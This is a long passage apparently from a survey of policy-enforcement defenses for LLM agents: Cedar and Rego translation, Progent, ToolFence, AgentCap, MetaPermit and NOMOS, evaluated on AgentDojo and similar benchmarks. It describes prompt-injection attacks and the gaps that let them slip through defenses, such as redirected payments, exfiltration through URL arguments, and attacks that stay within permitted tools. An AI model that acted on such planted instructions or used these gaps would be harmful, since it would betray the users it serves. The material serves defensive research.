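Even with typed fields, code outside the policy still has to do a good deal of work. Medical software exchanges records in the FHIR format, which gives each drug a list of codings. Each coding names a coding system and gives the drug's code in that system. One of the rules copied from the server requires the system to be NDC, which is used for drugs in the United States.

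Cedar can't pick an item out of a list, so a Python function sends it the first coding's system as the field `medication_coding_system`. A prescription with two codings therefore passes only if the NDC coding comes first, although FHIR gives the first coding no special status. The recorded runs generally had only one coding per drug, so this didn't affect the results.

Another derived attribute, `dosing_complete`, records whether a prescription's dosing instructions include when to take the drug, by what route, and how much. A prescription can contain several instructions. One comment describes the field as true if every instruction is complete, and another as true if at least one is. The Cedar rule only tests whether the field is false, so it is the same under either definition. An auditor would have to read the Python code to find out whether a prescription with a mix of complete and incomplete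 instructions can pass.

Facts about the conversation are even less certain. The rule on urgency depends on the field `user_specified_urgency`, which the software sets by searching the user's messages for words such as "rush", "expedite" and "urgent". Unless the search handles negation, a doctor who writes that a test is not urgent would authorise an urgent one. The software looks for an allergy check in the same way, using words such as "reviewed", "verified" and "none".

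Mondl and colleagues argue that an attacker can't use persuasion to get around a policy engine's rules, because the engine doesn't read the conversation. This is true of Cedar, but other code in their system reads the conversation and passes Cedar a description of what happened in it.

Sending two requests for one call also hides conflicts between rules. Suppose a doctor asks for a routine blood test. If the assistant sets the priority to "routine", a typed rule copied from the server blocks the order, because that server accepts only "stat". If the assistant sets the priority to "stat", the text rule on urgency blocks it, because the doctor didn't ask for an urgent test. The order passes both rules only if the assistant leaves the priority out. Cedar's analysis is unlikely to find this conflict, because the two rules apply to different actions and the schema doesn't record that both actions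 describe the same call.

### Why the block rates are hard to interpret

Hong's team had recorded the assistant in three set-ups. In the first, it had only generic tools for reading from and writing to the database. In the second, it had a separate tool for each kind of operation. The third added the team's 23 checks to the separate tools. In each set-up, the assistant attempted 300 ordinary tasks and 50 adversarial ones, in which the user tried to make it break a rule. One adversarial run is missing from the replays.

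The table shows how many runs Cedar blocked. The last column follows from the other two by subtraction.

| Tasks and set-up | All runs | Runs that tried to write | Runs that didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, generic tools | 91 of 300 | 89 of 89 | 2 of 211 |
| Ordinary, separate tools | 173 of 300 | 79 of 84 | 94 of 216 |
| Ordinary, with Hong's checks | 167 of 300 | 85 of 86 | 82 of 214 |
| Adversarial, generic tools | 36 of 50 | 34 of 34 | 2 of 16 |
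| Adversarial, separate tools | 41 of 50 | 33 of 33 | 8 of 17 |
| Adversarial, with Hong's checks | 42 of 49 | 32 of 32 | 10 of 17 |

Mondl and colleagues treat the high blocking rates as a sign that their rules cover more of the policy than Hong's 23 checks. With separate tools, Cedar blocked 57.7 percent of ordinary runs and 94 percent of the ordinary runs that tried to write. But the ordinary tasks were not designed to tempt the assistant into breaking rules, and a policy with the single rule "no writing" would have scored 100 percent in the middle column. The printed rules blocked nearly every write in both kinds of task, so they barely distinguished attacks from normal work.

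The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, explain much of this. Both test whether the assistant has restated the patient's identity and the user has then confirmed it. In a hospital, an assistant that met this refusal could ask for confirmation and try again, so a blocked run is not necessarily a failed task. A replay can't show what would have happened, because the recorded assistant never receives the refusal. Mondl and colleagues didn't measure how many tasks the assistant would still have completed.

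The policy's rule on tool errors, which fired 346 times, might seriously impair a working assistant. The written policy asks the assistant to stop after an error, report it and propose safe next steps, but the Cedar version forbids every tool call while the last error is on record. This would prevent the kind of recovery that Hong and colleagues credit for their higher success rate.

Mondl and colleagues report that Cedar blocked 94 runs without a write on ordinary tasks with separate tools, although they also state that it can't block such runs. Several rules apply to reading, including the limit of 50 results and the rule on errors. With generic tools, Cedar blocked only 2 such runs, perhaps partly because the rule on query size names four retrieval tools that this version of the assistant didn't have.

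The claim of wider coverage is difficult to check because the paper gives no count of the rules that the pipeline translated. The Cedar files cite 17 items of the written policy, which has 56 items according to a comment and 88 rules according to the paper. The paper also describes all 49 adversarial runs in the last row as having got past Hong's checks, but in five of them the assistant refused and called no tool.

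Finally, most of the rules on writing data list the existing tools by name, so they would not cover a new tool for recording allergies. The general permit rule would allow the new tool unless another rule forbade it.

### Checking a draft against an approved target

Cedar's tools can tell Mondl's pipeline that a rule is badly formed or has no effect, but only a language model judges whether the rule means what the policy's author intended. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, describe a system that settles the meaning first and then lets Cedar's solver do the judging. It works in four steps:

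1. A model proposes a schema, one entity, attribute or action at a time, and a reviewer approves or rejects each proposal. The reviewer can be a person or another model.
2. The model works out which requests each sentence of the requirements affects and translates the sentence into a short Cedar condition. The reviewer approves these too.
3. Ordinary code combines the conditions into floors, which are requests that the policy must allow, and ceilings, which limit what it may allow.
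4. A model writes the policy, and the solver checks it against every floor and ceiling. After a failure, the model learns whether to tighten or loosen the policy and usually sees a request that the policy decides wrongly. It has 20 attempts by default.

For the shop, the floor might contain all refunds under $500 on the customer's own order, and the ceiling might exclude everything else. If the model's policy left out the ownership check, it would satisfy the floor but exceed the ceiling, and the solver would return a refund on somebody else's order as a counterexample.

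The schema needs the most careful review, because the later checks can only use the vocabulary it provides. Vatsa and colleagues give the example of a musician who lets band members download an album. If the schema gives each user a role, the condition becomes `principal.role == "band member"`, which admits the members of any band. If it links each album to a band and each band to its members, the condition can admit only members of the album's band. The role-based version would pass all the later checks, because the target would contain the same mistake.

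The accuracy test used 200 generated cases with reference policies, and both methods had the same schema and the same model, GPT-6-Luna. The solver found AutoCedar's policy equivalent to the reference in 178 cases (89 percent), compared with 132 (66 percent) when the model wrote the policy directly. Three AutoCedar runs didn't finish. In the other 19 failures, the policy met its target but the target was wrong, usually because a floor required access that the reference denied. A language model had written the requirements from structured specifications, so they were clearer than most real documents.

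### How much the feedback helps

A separate test used 100 tasks that came with a schema and a finished target. Vatsa and colleagues varied only what GPT-5.5 got to see:

| Information given to the model | Tasks solved | Mean violations left |
|---|---|---|
| Schema and description, one attempt | 85 | 15.58 |
| The same plus the target, one attempt | 84 | 0.27 |
| The solver's own messages, repeated attempts | 94 | 0.10 |
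| Messages that also give the direction of repair | 100 | 0.00 |

Seeing the target didn't help the model solve more tasks, but it brought the failed policies much closer to a solution. The last two rows involved similar numbers of attempts, so the clearer messages probably account for the final six tasks. The step from 84 to 94 is harder to explain, because the model got both feedback and extra attempts.

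Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, separated the effect of retrying from the effect of detailed feedback. They trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, to write Cedar. The trained model solved 42.93 percent of their test cases at the first attempt. Telling it only that it had failed and letting it try again added 2 points. Giving it the failed checks and example requests raised its score to 64 percent.

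Larger models also need such help. On the same test, GPT-6 Astra wrote valid Cedar in 97.87 percent of cases and Claude Opus 5 in every case, but only about a third of their policies met the full target. Zhou and colleagues describe a typical mistake. In one requirement, finance managers can pay an invoice only if it is approved or the request comes from the company's network, and only during business hours. A model may write the network exception as a separate permit rule. That rule looks reasonable, but it lets managers on the network make payments at night.

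The low scores are less certain because AutoCedar generated the targets for this test. In the other experiment, 19 of its 197 finished targets were wrong, so some of the policies that failed here may have been correct. Scores also vary a great deal between tests. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 85 out of 100 on the earlier tasks.

A fixed schema can make the job much easier for a trained model. Zhou and colleagues created 1,408 cases for one imaginary organisation with six actions, such as reading, sharing and approving a document. The small model solved 7.81 percent of the 256 test cases before further training on 1,024 of the other cases, and 94.92 percent afterwards, although every test case combined the rules in a new way.

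### A pipeline for Rego

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Prose2Policy (P2P)*, built a comparable pipeline for Rego, which has no solver of this kind. A model first extracts up to six elements from each sentence: the decision, subject, action, resource, any condition and any purpose. The software can compare these with an organisation's list of valid values, and it stops if the subject, action or resource is missing. The model then writes Rego that denies by default. Regal, a style checker, returns comments for the model to act on, and Open Policy Agent compiles the result and runs automatically generated tests.

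The pipeline rejected 96 of the 485 access-control sentences as too ambiguous and wrote policies for the other 389, of which 371 compiled. Of these, 82.2 percent passed the tests for requests they should allow, and 98.9 percent passed the tests for requests they should refuse.

The second figure is easy to achieve, because a policy that refuses everything would score 100 percent. The first is uncertain because the software derives each test from the same six elements as the policy. If the model misreads "managers and auditors" as "managers", both the policy and its test leave out the auditors, and the test passes. The tests can also be wrong when the policy is right, especially for nested conditions or times of day. When fixed rules generated the tests instead of a model, the pass rate for permitted requests fell to 62.1 percent.

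AutoCedar's 89 percent and Prose2Policy's 82.2 percent therefore measure different things. A solver compared AutoCedar's policies with independent reference policies over all possible requests in each case, while Prose2Policy checked its Rego policies with only a few tests from the same source as the policies. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy had no reference policies, and they didn't measure how much the list of valid values or the style checker contributed. They plan to separate test writing from policy writing.

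### The comparison that nobody ran

None of these studies tests typed rules against untyped ones with everything else held equal. A few results come near the question.

Vatsa and colleagues had both direct generation and AutoCedar write their own schemas for real requirements documents, including those of iTrust, a medical-records system. Direct generation produced broad actions and generic resources. Its schema could express 189 of 208 test requests, slightly more than AutoCedar's 181, but its policy decided only 51 correctly, compared with 179 for AutoCedar. The researchers think the broad vocabulary lost distinctions that the rules depend on. That is plausible, but AutoCedar also had a reviewer and a solver, which may explain some of the difference. On a university's course-registration system, direct generation decided 42 of 47 requests correctly.

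Without any policy engine, the assistant in Hong's recordings broke at least one of the 23 rules in 39 percent of ordinary tasks when it had generic tools, and in 23 percent when each operation had its own tool. Its success rate was slightly lower with separate tools, at 59 percent instead of 64. This comparison is about the tools the model sees, so it doesn't show whether rules on typed actions are more accurate.

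When Li and colleagues removed only the argument checks from ToolFence, the attack success rate rose from 5.1 to 24 percent. This is evidence that checking arguments helps, but it doesn't show whether typed fields or text patterns work better, because both check arguments.

Mondl and colleagues had most of what a direct test requires: one policy, one set of recorded calls and software that could send each call in either form. They replaced their text rule on query size with a typed one but published no results for the text version.

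## Experiments under attack: rules on tool names and rules on arguments

Security researchers have come closer to comparing the two designs directly. They can run the same agent against the same attacks several times, changing only what the rules check, and count how many attacks succeed and how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes.

### Attacks that need another tool and attacks that don't

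Most of these attacks are indirect prompt injections, in which the planted instructions reach the agent through an email, web page or bill. A test environment called AgentDojo has become the usual way to measure defences against them. It contains 97 tasks and 629 attack cases, each combining a user's task with an attacker's goal, according to *AgentDojo* (2024). The tasks cover office work, banking, travel and the messaging service Slack, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). After each run, ordinary code checks the simulated accounts and mailboxes, for example to see whether money has moved, so no language model has to judge the outcome.

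A rule on tool names can stop an attack only if the attack needs a tool that the user's task doesn't. Li and colleagues sorted the 629 cases by comparing the calls that each task requires with the calls that the attack requires:

| Tasks | Attack uses the task's own tools | Share of all cases | Attack needs another tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 42 | 29% | 102 |
| Slack | 19 | 18% | 86 |
| Office work | 18 | 8% | 222 |
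| Travel | 6 | 4% | 114 |
| All four | 85 | 14% | 524 |

The other 20 cases, all in travel, contain no harmful call that the researchers could compare. A policy that permitted exactly the tools each task needs would stop all 524 attacks that need another tool, but none of the other 85. Rules on arguments could then help only with those 85, about one attack in seven. In banking the share is 29 percent, because an agent often uses the same tool to pay a legitimate bill and to send money to a thief.

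### Hiding tools by tag

The simplest rule on tools hides forbidden tools from the model. Uppala (2026) tested this in *Prompts Don't Protect* with a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers. Each of 507 tools had a tag such as "payments" or "analytics", and each agent's token specified its role. The proxy listed only the tools whose tags were permitted for that role, and checked the tag again when a call arrived.

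Uppala wrote 200 tasks designed to get the agent to use a tool outside its role. In one, a user tells an analytics agent, "I'm the CFO," and demands an urgent refund of $5,000. The tasks use deceptive user requests rather than injected text. The table shows how often each model chose a forbidden tool.

| Model | All tools visible | Visible, with written instructions | Forbidden tools hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
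| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, because the test counted a failure when a model picked a forbidden tool from its list, and the proxy had already removed every such tool. Any model would have scored zero, provided that the tags and roles were right. The column therefore confirms that the software works but doesn't measure how well such rules fit real work.

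The other columns probably overstate the danger, because the software forced the models to call a tool in every trial. In a second test, Uppala let the models decline and gave them requests that their permitted tools couldn't satisfy. With written instructions alone, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no call in 99 percent of these cases, compared with 13 percent for Llama.

Compared with written instructions, hiding tools raised Llama's success rate on ordinary requests from 77.9 to 82.1 percent but lowered Qwen's from 60.7 to 48.6 percent. The proxy never refused a permitted call, so these changes came from the models choosing differently when shown a different list of tools.

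Uppala's rules don't look at arguments, so an agent with the payments role could issue a refund of any size.

### The same plans with and without argument conditions

The cleanest comparison is in Shavit (2026), *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and the catalogue of tools, and writes a plan. The plan lists the tools that the task needs, conditions on their arguments where the request determines a value, and sometimes an order of steps. The model receives no emails or web pages at this stage, so text planted in them can't influence the plan. Ordinary code then checks each tool call against the plan.

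Shavit applied these plans to recorded AgentDojo runs of a GPT-4o agent, switching individual checks on and off. The results cover 76 tasks that Shavit hadn't used to design the system.

| What the code checks | Attacks that succeed | Ordinary tasks with a call flagged or blocked | Ordinary tasks with a call blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.7% | – | – |
| Tool names | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
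| Tool names and arguments | 4.3% | 32.9% | 16.2% |
| Tool names and order | 7.3% | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| All checks | 2.0% | 40.4% | 31.1% |

Rules on tool names provide most of the protection. Adding rules on arguments more than halves the number of attacks that still succeed, but it also doubles the share of ordinary tasks in which the system flags something.

The last column understates the drawbacks of the argument conditions. The system blocks calls to tools outside the plan but only flags calls with unexpected arguments for review, so adding argument conditions can't increase the number of blocked tasks. In the attack column, however, a flagged call counts as stopped. An operator would get both the 4.3 percent and the 16.2 percent only if a reviewer rejected every flagged attack and approved every flagged legitimate call.

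Shavit tried a second language model as the reviewer. The reviewer was given the request, the plan and the earlier calls, but none of the text that the tools had returned. In a version that exempted harmless lookups, it approved none of 226 harmful calls but only 7 of 28 legitimate ones, so most false alarms would still need a person or end in a refusal.

Shavit classified 44 of AgentDojo's 69 tools as only reading the user's own data. Exempting these tools cut the share of blocked tasks from 16.2 to 8.8 percent, both under rules on names and under rules on names and arguments, and let no additional attack reach its harmful step. Exempting get_webpage as well raised attack success from 2.0 to 5.8 percent with all the other checks in place. The tool's name suggests that it only reads, but the address it takes as an argument can carry stolen data to the attacker's server.

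A replay can't show how an agent reacts to a refusal. The agent might find another way to carry out the attack or to finish the user's task. AgentDojo's own tool filter, in which a model picks the tools before the agent begins, has been tested in live runs with the same agent. Shavit calculates from the published records that 6.5 percent of attacks succeeded and that the agent completed 69.7 percent of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the 67.1 percent without a defence. But when Li and colleagues used an adapted version of the filter with Qwen3-max, the share of tasks completed fell from 66.3 to 48.3 percent. The effect of restricting tools by name on task completion evidently depends on the set-up and on how well the model predicts which tools a task will need.

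### Progent: rules that change during a task

A plan written in advance can't include what the agent has yet to discover. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the rules change as the task proceeds. Each rule permits or forbids a named tool and can test the tool's arguments with comparisons, lists and text patterns. As in Cedar, forbid rules take priority, and any call that no rule permits is denied.

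In the main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the actions in an email from alice@gmail.com with the subject "TODOs for the week".

1. A language model reads the request and writes the first policy, which permits only a search for that sender and subject.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack. The model proposes rules for reading emails, looking up Slack details and sending Slack messages.
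3. The lookup shows that the user's Slack name is alice. The model narrows the last rule to messages addressed to alice.
4. One of the recent emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the inbox to eve@evil.com. If this fools the model, it may propose a rule permitting send_email.

By step 4, the policy amounts to this:

```
allow search_emails   when sender == "alice@gmail.com"
                      and subject == "TODOs for the week"
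allow read_emails     when recent == 20
allow get_slack_info
allow send_slack_msg  when to == "alice"
```

Before any change takes effect, a solver checks whether the new policy would allow a call that the old one refuses, much as Cedar's analysis does. If it finds no such call, the change is a narrowing, and Progent applies it automatically, as in step 3. Steps 2 and 4 are expansions and need approval. If the approver rejects step 4, Progent blocks the email to Eve, but the agent can still post its summary.

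A list of tool names would also have stopped this attack, because the attacker needs send_email. The condition on the recipient becomes necessary if the attacker instead plants an instruction to send the inbox to somebody else on Slack.

The solver guarantees that permissions can't grow without approval, but the approver must still judge which expansions are legitimate, and here both the legitimate one and the illegitimate one come from an email. A narrowing can also be wrong. If an attacker could falsify the Slack lookup, the model might restrict messages to the attacker's name. Progent would apply this restriction at once, because it narrows the earlier rule, which allowed every recipient.

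On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 percent with little effect on task completion. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), a collection of attacks on ten kinds of agent, it reduced the rate from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. Most of the ASB attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

Only 6 percent of updates on AgentDojo were expansions, so a human approver would have had fairly little to review. But in the main test, the software approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. The solver therefore stopped nothing, and the 1.0 percent attack success rate reflects how well GPT-4o wrote and updated the rules. With no updates to the first policy, 2.5 percent of attacks succeeded. Having a person review the first policy and every expansion reduced the rate to zero.

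Shi and colleagues also compared Progent with AgentDojo's tool filter. With the filter, more attacks succeeded and the agent completed fewer tasks. They attribute this to the filter ignoring arguments, so that it must either remove a tool the task needs or allow every use of it. This comparison is weaker evidence than Shavit's, because Progent also updates its rules and the filter doesn't.

### When the request doesn't name the recipient

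Rules drawn from the user's request can restrict an argument only to values given in the request. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, ran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks with a small open model, Gemma 4 26B. The attack success rate fell from 46.5 to 5.6 percent, leaving 16 successful attacks. Twelve of them came from two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill, in one case "like last month". Neither request gave an account number, so Progent had no value to put in the rule and allowed payments to the attacker's account.

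NOMOS, the researchers' own system, takes its rules from the organisation's written policy and keeps them fixed. Its rule for payments permits only recipients whom the user has named or who appear in the transaction history. No money reached the attacker's account in 288 runs. The agent completed 70.8 percent of ordinary tasks under NOMOS, 62.5 percent under Progent and 79.2 percent with no defence. There were only 16 tasks, so the difference between NOMOS and Progent could be due to chance.

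The fixed rule is also too strict for one of the bills. The legitimate payee's account appears only in the bill file, so NOMOS blocks that payment along with the attacker's. To allow the legitimate payment and still block the attacker's, a rule has to distinguish the bill the user asked the agent to pay from other text the agent read.

### ToolFence: a permitted source for each argument

A permission to call send_money normally accepts any recipient. Li and colleagues' system, ToolFence, sets a separate rule for each argument. The rule can require an exact value from the user's request or a trusted record, require the value to come from a particular field in a particular tool's result, or leave the argument free if it carries no authority. For the bill, the permission could require the account number to come from the file that the user named, so a number from an unrelated email would fail.

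Each permission also has a place in the workflow and a limited number of uses. If the agent needs a permission that the original plan lacks, a separate language model reviews the proposed addition. Ordinary code still checks the arguments of the call.

On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, attack success fell from 21.2 percent to zero, and completed ordinary tasks from 66.3 to 64.3 percent. The test that removed only the argument checks used a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, and attacks from ASB:

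| Version of ToolFence | Attacks that succeed | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.4% | 40.1% |
| Complete system | 5.1% | 44.3% |
| Without argument checks | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| Without permissions added during the task | 4.8% | 35.8% |

In ToolFence, argument checks reduced the share of attacks that succeeded by 19 percentage points, compared with 5 in Shavit's replay, and reduced the share of tasks completed by less than 1 point. The mixture of attacks probably explains part of the difference in protection. The smaller loss of completed tasks may be because ToolFence specifies where values missing from the request must come from, while Shavit's plans leave those values unrestricted or contain guesses. Fixing the list of permissions in advance reduced task completion in ToolFence much more than argument checks did.

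In a smaller test, Li and colleagues collected 285 unauthorised proposals and added the checks one at a time. Checking the tool stopped 31 of them, and checking the source of the arguments stopped another 23. Checking the workflow stage and then the limit on uses stopped 113 more each. The researchers had added wrong-stage and repeated calls to the collection themselves, so these numbers don't show how common each kind of attack is. None of the checks rejected any of the 227 legitimate proposals.

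Five attacks got past all the checks. All five came from one task, in which the user's request gave the attacker's account as that of a "new landlord". Because the number came from the user, checking its source could not reveal the attack. ToolFence would have the same problem if a thief changed the account number in the bill itself.

### AgentCap: untrusted fields and protected arguments

Tests like these concern an argument's provenance, meaning where its value came from. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, make provenance part of a policy that developers write before the agent runs. A shortened version of their banking rule reads:

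```
grant send_money {
    action: write
    resource: "bank_account/transfers"
    intent: [pay_bill, send_payment]
    requires: [get_balance]
    ttl: 30s
    budget: 1
    bound_params: [recipient]
}
```

The last line checks where the recipient came from. Elsewhere in the policy, developers label the fields of each tool's results as trusted or untrusted. AgentCap records the values that appear in each field and refuses a payment if its recipient appears only in untrusted fields. It still accepts an account number that appears in both the user's request and a suspicious email. If all the conditions hold, AgentCap issues a signed permission for one call, valid for 30 seconds.

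The `intent` line gives little protection by itself, because a manipulated model can output "pay_bill" as easily as one that hasn't been manipulated. The rule also does not protect the amount, so planted text could still increase a payment to the right person.

AgentCap reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 45.63 to 5.09 percent for an agent based on GPT-4o, and from 33.23 percent to zero for one based on GPT-5.4. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell by 3.1 and 7.2 percentage points respectively. The attacks that still worked on GPT-4o targeted only the agent's written answer, used an unprotected argument, or passed a value through an unlabelled field. Both agents ran under the same policy, so the policy had the same gaps for GPT-5.4, even though no attack on that model exploited them successfully.

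Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also ran Progent with GPT-4o. It completed 68.04 percent of ordinary tasks, compared with 78.35 percent for AgentCap, because Progent's generated rules often refused legitimate values that the model hadn't anticipated. AgentCap had an advantage because its developers wrote its policies after reading the descriptions of the users' tasks, though they froze the policies before the test. They also didn't test AgentCap without its provenance check, so the results don't separate the effect of that check from the effects of the limits on purpose, order and number of calls.

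### MetaPermit: properties that a model infers

AgentCap requires someone to label every field and protected argument. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having a language model describe each proposed call in terms of five general properties, which fixed rules then test. In the paper's example, Alice asks her agent to refund $1,500 to Bob, but a note in the transaction list tells the agent to send the money to Eve.

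| Property | Payment to Bob | Payment to Eve |
|---|---|---|
| Does the user want an action? | yes | yes |
| Is the goal clear? | clear | clear |
| How risky is it? | high | high |
| Does the tool fit the goal? | directly | directly |
| Do the arguments fit the request? | yes | no |

Rules that tested only the first four would treat the two payments alike. MetaPermit has an ordered list of eight rules, followed by a default refusal. The fourth rule refuses any call whose arguments don't fit the request, so it stops the payment to Eve. The experiment used the same list for every task, and no rule in it refers to refunds, emails or any other tool.

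The researchers used AgentDojo and AgentDyn, an extension with longer tasks in which the agent must sometimes follow instructions from third parties. With the model Qwen3-235B, attack success fell from 26.49 percent to zero, and the share of user tasks completed under attack fell from 62.37 to 50.13 percent. Most of the loss came from AgentDyn, where completion of shopping tasks dropped from 45.11 to 9.33 percent. This may be due to the inferring model's instructions, which tell it to distrust a value that appears only in tool results unless the request makes it necessary. In an open-ended task, an agent often has to find such values itself.

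An experiment that removed the property about arguments says little about its value. Of 105 attacks, two succeeded without it and one with it.

In a harder test, Ma and colleagues gave the inferring model 95 malicious calls directly, along with planted text that revealed the rules and asked the model for answers that would satisfy them. MetaPermit refused all 95. On its own, the question about the tool would have blocked 94 and the question about arguments all 95, so this test shows little about what arguments add.

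The planted text lowered the stated risk in 16.8 percent of cases. In about 2 percent, it also changed the answer on whether the user wanted an action. The paper describes this answer as immune because it depends only on the user's request, but in practice one model answers all five questions together, with the tool results in its input.

The answers also vary without an attack. The researchers submitted 50 calls 20 times each, and MetaPermit reached the same decision every time for only 42 percent of them. A model that answered "permit" or "deny" directly was consistent for 32 percent. The comparison gives MetaPermit an advantage, because its model had detailed definitions and a warning about untrusted text, while the other model had only a short description of the risks.

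A declared property, by contrast, such as the label "untrusted" on a field, doesn't change from one run to the next, and a developer can correct a wrong label once for all later calls. But a declaration covers only the tools and arguments that somebody has considered, as the remaining attacks on AgentCap show. Inferred properties cover a new tool at once, but every call brings a new chance of error. For the shop's refunds, where the tool and its two arguments are known, declaring the limit and the source of the order number is safer. Inference is more useful where nobody can list the tools or purposes in advance, and it could also supplement a fixed limit by refusing calls that the limit allows.

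### What fixed attacks leave out

Most of these results come from attacks that the researchers chose before they tested the defence. *AutoDojo* (2026) compares such fixed attacks with newly generated ones. On tasks involving GitHub and shopping, PIGuard, a filter that looks for suspicious text, stopped every fixed attack against a GPT-4o-mini agent, but 11.7 and 13.3 percent of the generated attacks succeeded.

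Rewording an attack doesn't help against a rule that checks the recipient of a payment, because the attacker's text isn't an input to the rule. The attacker has to find a harmful call that the rule permits. In the NOMOS experiment, the agent diverted an injected payment to a known payee in 8 of the 288 runs. The policy allowed these payments, and the benchmark counted the attacks as failures because the money didn't reach the attacker.

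Some of the studies tried to get around the defence. Shi and colleagues planted text telling Progent's policy writer to permit the tools the attack needed, and also used software that searches for effective attacks. Attack success rates rose only slightly, even with every expansion approved. Ma and colleagues tried to manipulate the answers about each call, but didn't look for malicious calls that fit the user's request more closely. Shavit tested no attacks designed against the system.

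ToolFence did much worse on AgentLAB than on AgentDojo. In AgentLAB, software had refined the attacks in advance and spread each one over several emails, files and search results. With Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate from 76.3 to 29.4 percent on AgentLAB, while the rate with ToolFence on AgentDojo was zero. The planted records made the harmful step look like a necessary part of the task, and the reviewing model sometimes granted a permission that was too broad.

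A fixed set of attacks can also become too easy to resist. Shavit tried a live test with a current agent, but none of the attacks worked even without a defence, so the rules had nothing to prevent. The large reductions above mostly come from models that were easier to fool.

The choice of attacks matters especially when comparing rules on tool names with rules on arguments. In AgentDojo, 524 attacks need another tool and 85 don't, but that split depends on how its designers happened to write the attacks. Li and colleagues found that the tool filter stopped many of the attacks that need another tool but was noticeably weaker against those that don't. An attacker who knows that the shop checks only tool names can keep to process_refund and change the order or the amount.
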